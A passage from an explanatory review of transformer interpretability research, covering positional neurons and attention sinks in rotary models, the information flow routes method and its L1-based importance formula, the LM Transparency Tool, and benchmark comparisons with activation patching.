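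No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the mutual-information test on a rotary model, so it remains untested whether these models have positional neurons like OPT's. Gurnee and colleagues included Pythia-160M, which is partly rotary, but reported positional neurons only for GPT-2.

Other experiments suggest that these neurons would receive less positional information. Ruscio and colleagues found traces of absolute position in the attention scores of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, partly carried by the residual stream. The traces were strongest in the first five tokens and small beyond the first 25. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer models on an artificial task that required judging distances between words. In the rotary model, a single head in the first layer handled nearly all the positional processing, and removing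 it cut accuracy by about 60%.

*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could recover absolute position from a model's internal vectors. The classifier explained 6% to 32% of the variation in a rotary (RoPE) model, depending on the layer, and up to 99% in a model with absolute encoding. However, these models read text in both directions, so they lack the restriction to earlier tokens that reveals position in Llama or OPT. By contrast, *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) reports that the small differences RoPE introduces grow as they pass through the layers.

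The closest finding about individual neurons is in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). In three generations of Llama and in Mistral, they found one or two early neurons per model that add a very large vector at the first token. Later heads give that token a large share of their attention, a pattern called an attention sink. In Llama 2, heads in the first layer tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, which lets the model distinguish it from the others.

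These neurons are not strictly positional, because repeating one word many times also triggers them (about 1,000 times in Llama 2 and 4,000 in Llama 3). They seem to detect that no different token comes before the current one, which is normally true only at the start. They would also fail Voita and colleagues' test for positional neurons, since a neuron that fires only at the first of 2,048 positions scores 0.004.

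Researchers disagree about how much the attention sink depends on position and how much on the start marker that Llama puts before every text. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed the marker from Llama 3.2 1B and found that 79% of heads, averaged over layers, still attended strongly to the first position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that Llama 2 also keeps its sink without the marker, and that altering the rotary encoding hardly changes the sink. But when Ruscio and colleagues replaced the marker in Llama 3.2 1B with a random uncommon token, the sink almost vanished. The studies used different measures, which may explain part of the conflict.

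Peng and colleagues also measured a signal that neurons could use to detect position. In Llama 3.1 8B without the marker, the average length of the first attention block's output fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.66 eight tokens later and 0.59 after 64. This difference could distinguish the opening of a text from the rest, but the length probably changes too little later in the text to support position ranges as exact as those in OPT's 125M model.

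## Information flow routes and the LM Transparency Tool

Ferrando and Voita trace a single prediction backwards through the model and call the result information flow routes. The neuron study instead counted how often neurons fired over millions of tokens.

### The graph and the importance formula

The method treats the model's computation as a graph. Each node is the residual stream of one token at one depth, with one node after every attention block and one after every feed-forward block. Each edge is a vector that goes into the sum at a node. A node after a feed-forward block has only two incoming edges, the residual stream from just before the block and the block's output.

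A node after an attention block has many more inputs, because each head's output can be split into a separate vector for each token the head attends to. The Mary and John prompt has 14 tokens and GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so at the last token each attention block adds 168 vectors to the residual stream.

The importance formula divides the credit for a sum *y* among the vectors *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ that form it:

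proximity(*z*ⱼ, *y*) = max(‖*y*‖₁ − ‖*z*ⱼ − *y*‖₁, 0)

importance(*z*ⱼ, *y*) = proximity(*z*ⱼ, *y*) / Σₖ proximity(*z*ₖ, *y*)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm of a vector, the total of its entries' absolute values. A vector is more important the closer it is to the sum, and has zero importance if it is no closer than a vector of zeros. The importances at each node add up to 1.

The two cases below are made up and do not come from the paper. In both, the vectors add up to (3, 1), which has an L1 length of 4.

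| Case | Vector | Distance from (3, 1) | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both vectors add | (3, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| One vector subtracts | (4, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| | (−1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When both vectors add to the sum, the split of importance matches what each one contributes. But a component that only subtracts can change the result and still have an importance of zero, as (−1, 0) does here, even though the sum would have been (4, 1) without it. Heavier cancellation can leave the importance undefined. For example, (7, 1) and (−4, 0) also add up to (3, 1), but both have a proximity of zero, so the importance is zero divided by zero.

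The formula comes from ALTI, a method for measuring how much each input token contributes to a prediction, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022). Earlier work had scored vectors by their Euclidean length. Ferrando and colleagues objected that length ignores direction, and that a few dimensions with extremely large values dominate Euclidean length in these models because it squares every entry. They used L1 distance instead. To test ALTI, they deleted the tokens it ranked highest from the inputs of BERT and two related models. This changed predictions more than deleting the tokens that gradient-based methods ranked highest. The result is good evidence for the formula, but the test covered only input tokens, not heads or blocks.

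### Tracing a prediction backwards

The search uses a minimum importance, the threshold τ:

1. Start from the final residual stream vector at the position where the model makes its prediction.
2. Calculate the importance of every vector that went into it.
3. Keep the edges with an importance above τ and discard the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every node that a kept edge comes from, down to the token embeddings.

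For their diagram of the Mary and John prediction, Ferrando and Voita set τ to 0.04. Since the importances at a node add up to 1, at most 24 edges into any node can pass that threshold. The search can therefore discard many small contributions that are large in total. For example, if 50 of the 168 vectors from an attention block each had an importance of 0.01, the search would discard all of them, even though they would account for half the sum.

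Importance is also a local measure. ALTI multiplies shares from layer to layer to estimate how much of the final vector comes from each input token, but the routes use only the share at each node. If an edge with an importance of 0.05 leads into a node whose outgoing edge also has an importance of 0.05, both edges pass the threshold, even though their product is only 0.25% of the vector above.

The search starts from the whole final vector rather than the score of "Mary", so the routes can include a head that helps form this vector whether it promotes "Mary", "John" or neither. The method also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it counts a head's output vector but not the head's effect on where later heads attend.

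### Comparison with activation patching

Ferrando and Voita extracted routes for many Mary and John prompts in GPT-2 small and counted how often each head appeared. The routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching, but several heads outside that circuit also appeared in nearly every route. Comparing the counts with those for prompts containing three different names filtered out these generic heads. Routes can therefore isolate the heads specific to a task, but only with the kind of contrasting prompt that patching also needs.

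Ferrando and Voita also tried prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found a circuit for this task in 2023 by patching with contrasting prompts in which the first year ends in "01". On those prompts, the routes still contained the heads that mattered for the original task. Ferrando and Voita explained that the model still has to compare numbers, since "00" would be wrong after "01". When they changed the first year's ending to "00", the "greater-than" heads became less important. They concluded that patching is fragile because its results depend on the prompt the experimenter chooses.

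The experiment supports a weaker claim, because it compared routes on different prompts and did not repeat the patching with "00". A head can also appear in the routes for two prompts while carrying different information, such as "32" in one and "01" in the other. Patching can detect that difference but counting active heads can't, so the two sets of results need not conflict.

The speed advantage is clearer. ACDC, an algorithm that uses patching to search for circuits automatically, takes 8 minutes on one GPU for 50 Mary and John prompts, according to its developers. Ferrando and Voita's method extracted the routes in 5 seconds, about a hundredth of the time. However, researchers were already developing gradient-based approximations of patching that need only a few runs of the model. Ferrando and Voita did not time their method against those.

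### What the routes showed in Llama 2

Because routes work on any text, Ferrando and Voita could also study ordinary web pages. They measured the importance of every head and feed-forward block in Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences.

With few exceptions, heads that draw mainly on the previous token were by far the most important in their layers. The lower layers also had important subword-merging heads, which bring in information from the earlier pieces of a word when the model processes a later piece.

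Unusually, the residual stream at the first period in a text passed through most layers almost unchanged, and the period functioned for later tokens like the marker at the beginning of the text. This happened even when the period belonged to an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

Some attention heads in Llama 2 specialised in particular kinds of text. The most important heads for addition problems were among the least important on web text, and code and non-English text each had their own specialised heads. Addition and subtraction mostly used the same heads, though a few were active for only one of the two. The researchers did not switch off any of these heads, so it is unclear whether Llama 2 would add less accurately without the addition heads.

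### A session with the LM Transparency Tool

Tufanov and colleagues built a graphical interface for the routes and combined it with vocabulary projection. A session might go like this:

1. The user picks a model, enters the Mary and John prompt and runs it. GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 are available from the start.
2. Clicking the triangle above the last token brings up the routes for that prediction. Green lines show attention edges and purple squares show feed-forward blocks.
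3. The user adjusts the threshold. A lower one gives a denser graph.
4. Clicking a green line shows which heads connected the two tokens. Clicking a square shows which neurons in that block contributed most.
5. Clicking a head or neuron lists the tokens it promotes and suppresses.

For each head, the tool displays a map of attention weights and a map of contributions. The weights always add up to 1, even for a head that contributes almost nothing, while the contributions add up to the head's importance. The tool also lists the neurons that contributed most to the prediction, rather than those with the highest values, as earlier tools did, so users need not interpret thousands of neurons that played little part. But if it scores neurons with the same formula as edges, the list could miss neurons such as OPT's "school" detector, which mainly subtracts.

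Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool on models of up to 30 billion parameters. It runs on one machine, and they warned that models spread over several machines might not work. For safety research, they proposed checking whether a model follows different routes when it behaves as desired and when it does not. They also suggested looking for components that amplify bias and for signs that a model has memorised an answer instead of computing it. They reported no experiments on these uses.

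Facebook Research's *LLM Transparency Tool* page on Hugging Face lists a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, so the program is not strictly open source. A later tool, *InTraVisTo* (2025), also works backwards from the top layer, but it passes the shares down from layer to layer. Its diagrams therefore show each block's share of the total flow, which the local importances in the routes do not.

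### An independent test

Ferrando and Voita made no interventions, so they did not check whether the model could still do a task using only the edges in its routes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

They used each method to score the edges in a model, then built circuits of increasing size from the scores, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. For each circuit, they replaced the values on all other edges with values from a contrasting prompt. They then measured how far the model still preferred the right answer to the answer that fits the contrasting prompt. On their scale, the full model scores 1 and a model with every edge replaced scores 0. If *f*(*k*) is the result for a circuit with a share *k* of the edges, the circuit-model distance is

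CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

A lower score is better, and 0 means that circuits of every size behave like the full model. The largest circuits tested had 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. The researchers drew straight lines between the measured points, so a method whose circuits preserved none of the model's behavior at 50% or below would score 0.75. Randomly chosen edges scored about the same.

The EAP-IG-inputs method generally did best. It estimates how much patching each edge would change the answer, using gradients averaged over several steps between the original and the contrasting prompt. The table compares it with information flow routes (IFR in the benchmark).

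| Model and task | IFR | Random edges | EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Mary and John | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Mary and John | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mary and John | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Across all 11 combinations of model and task, IFR beat random edges in eight and EAP-IG-inputs in none. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts IFR's average over the five Llama 3.1 tasks at 0.59. The same calculation gives 0.74 for random edges and 0.10 for EAP-IG-inputs.

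The result for Llama on the Mary and John task is the most damaging. A score well above 0.75 suggests that some circuits pushed the model towards the wrong name. The result also held on a separate test set with new names, where IFR scored 0.89.

Ferrando and Voita could reply that routes are meant to include everything that contributes to a prediction, while the MIB benchmark scores only what differs between two prompts. A head that does the same job on both prompts belongs in the routes, but it uses up some of the edges allowed in the circuit without improving the score. EAP-IG-inputs has an advantage because it chooses edges using the same contrast as the benchmark.

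Mueller and colleagues also had to adapt the method. Importances add up to 1 at every node, so they are not comparable between nodes, and the highest-scoring edges in the whole model do not make a sensible circuit. The researchers therefore started at the output and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge that connected to the circuit so far. They also scored direct links between components, whereas the original method follows the residual stream step by step. They did not try subtracting the importances on the contrasting prompt, a step that had removed the generic heads in Ferrando and Voita's own experiment.

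One benchmark result supports this reply. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to use a known circuit for the Mary and John task, so they could check directly whether each method identified the right edges. IFR and EAP-IG-inputs both scored 0.71, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

But the reply does not explain why IFR did worse than random edges on Llama. If the routes contained what produces the right name, keeping them should preserve more of the model's preference than keeping random edges. The fixed attention weights may be part of the reason. In GPT-2's circuit for this task, some heads make later heads attend less to "John", and the importance formula does not count this effect. If Llama works similarly, a circuit without those links could easily copy the wrong name.

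### Later uses and successors

Several researchers have used routes where patching was impractical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same but Different*, used both routes and patching to test whether models process English and Chinese with the same components. In BLOOM-560M, how often each head appeared in the routes had a correlation of 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions of the Mary and John task, compared with 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task.

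The unrelated task was to put a verb into the past tense. Chinese verbs do not change form for tense, so Zhang and colleagues could not write the matched pairs of Chinese prompts that patching needs, but they could still extract routes. In a Qwen model, one late head appeared often in the English routes and rarely in the Chinese ones. Patching on the English prompts had also picked out this head, and its output favoured past-tense words. They valued routes for needing no matched prompts, but found that routes tend to produce larger circuits with more generic components.

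In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used information flow routes to trace how OLMo-7B recalls facts at 40 points during training and again when training was complete. They chose the method mainly because it takes little compute. The number of attention heads active in the routes grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024.

*Sparse or Dense?* (2026), a study by other researchers of models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, keeps the backward search but scores each edge by the L1 length of its vector, so vectors that subtract get some credit. In the made-up case above, (−1, 0) would score 1 instead of 0, and (4, 1) would score 5. However, the objection that led to ALTI applies again, because length ignores direction.

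Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, added a check that the original experiments lacked. They multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, follow the strongest links back from the answer, and switch those links off. Switching them off cut the correct name's lead by 5.30 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.13 for the same number of random links. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that this comparison favors their method, because the chosen links carry far more attention than random ones.

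In 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues published attribution graphs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these graphs as tracing learned features, such as "refusal" or "grammar checking", instead of whole heads and feed-forward blocks.
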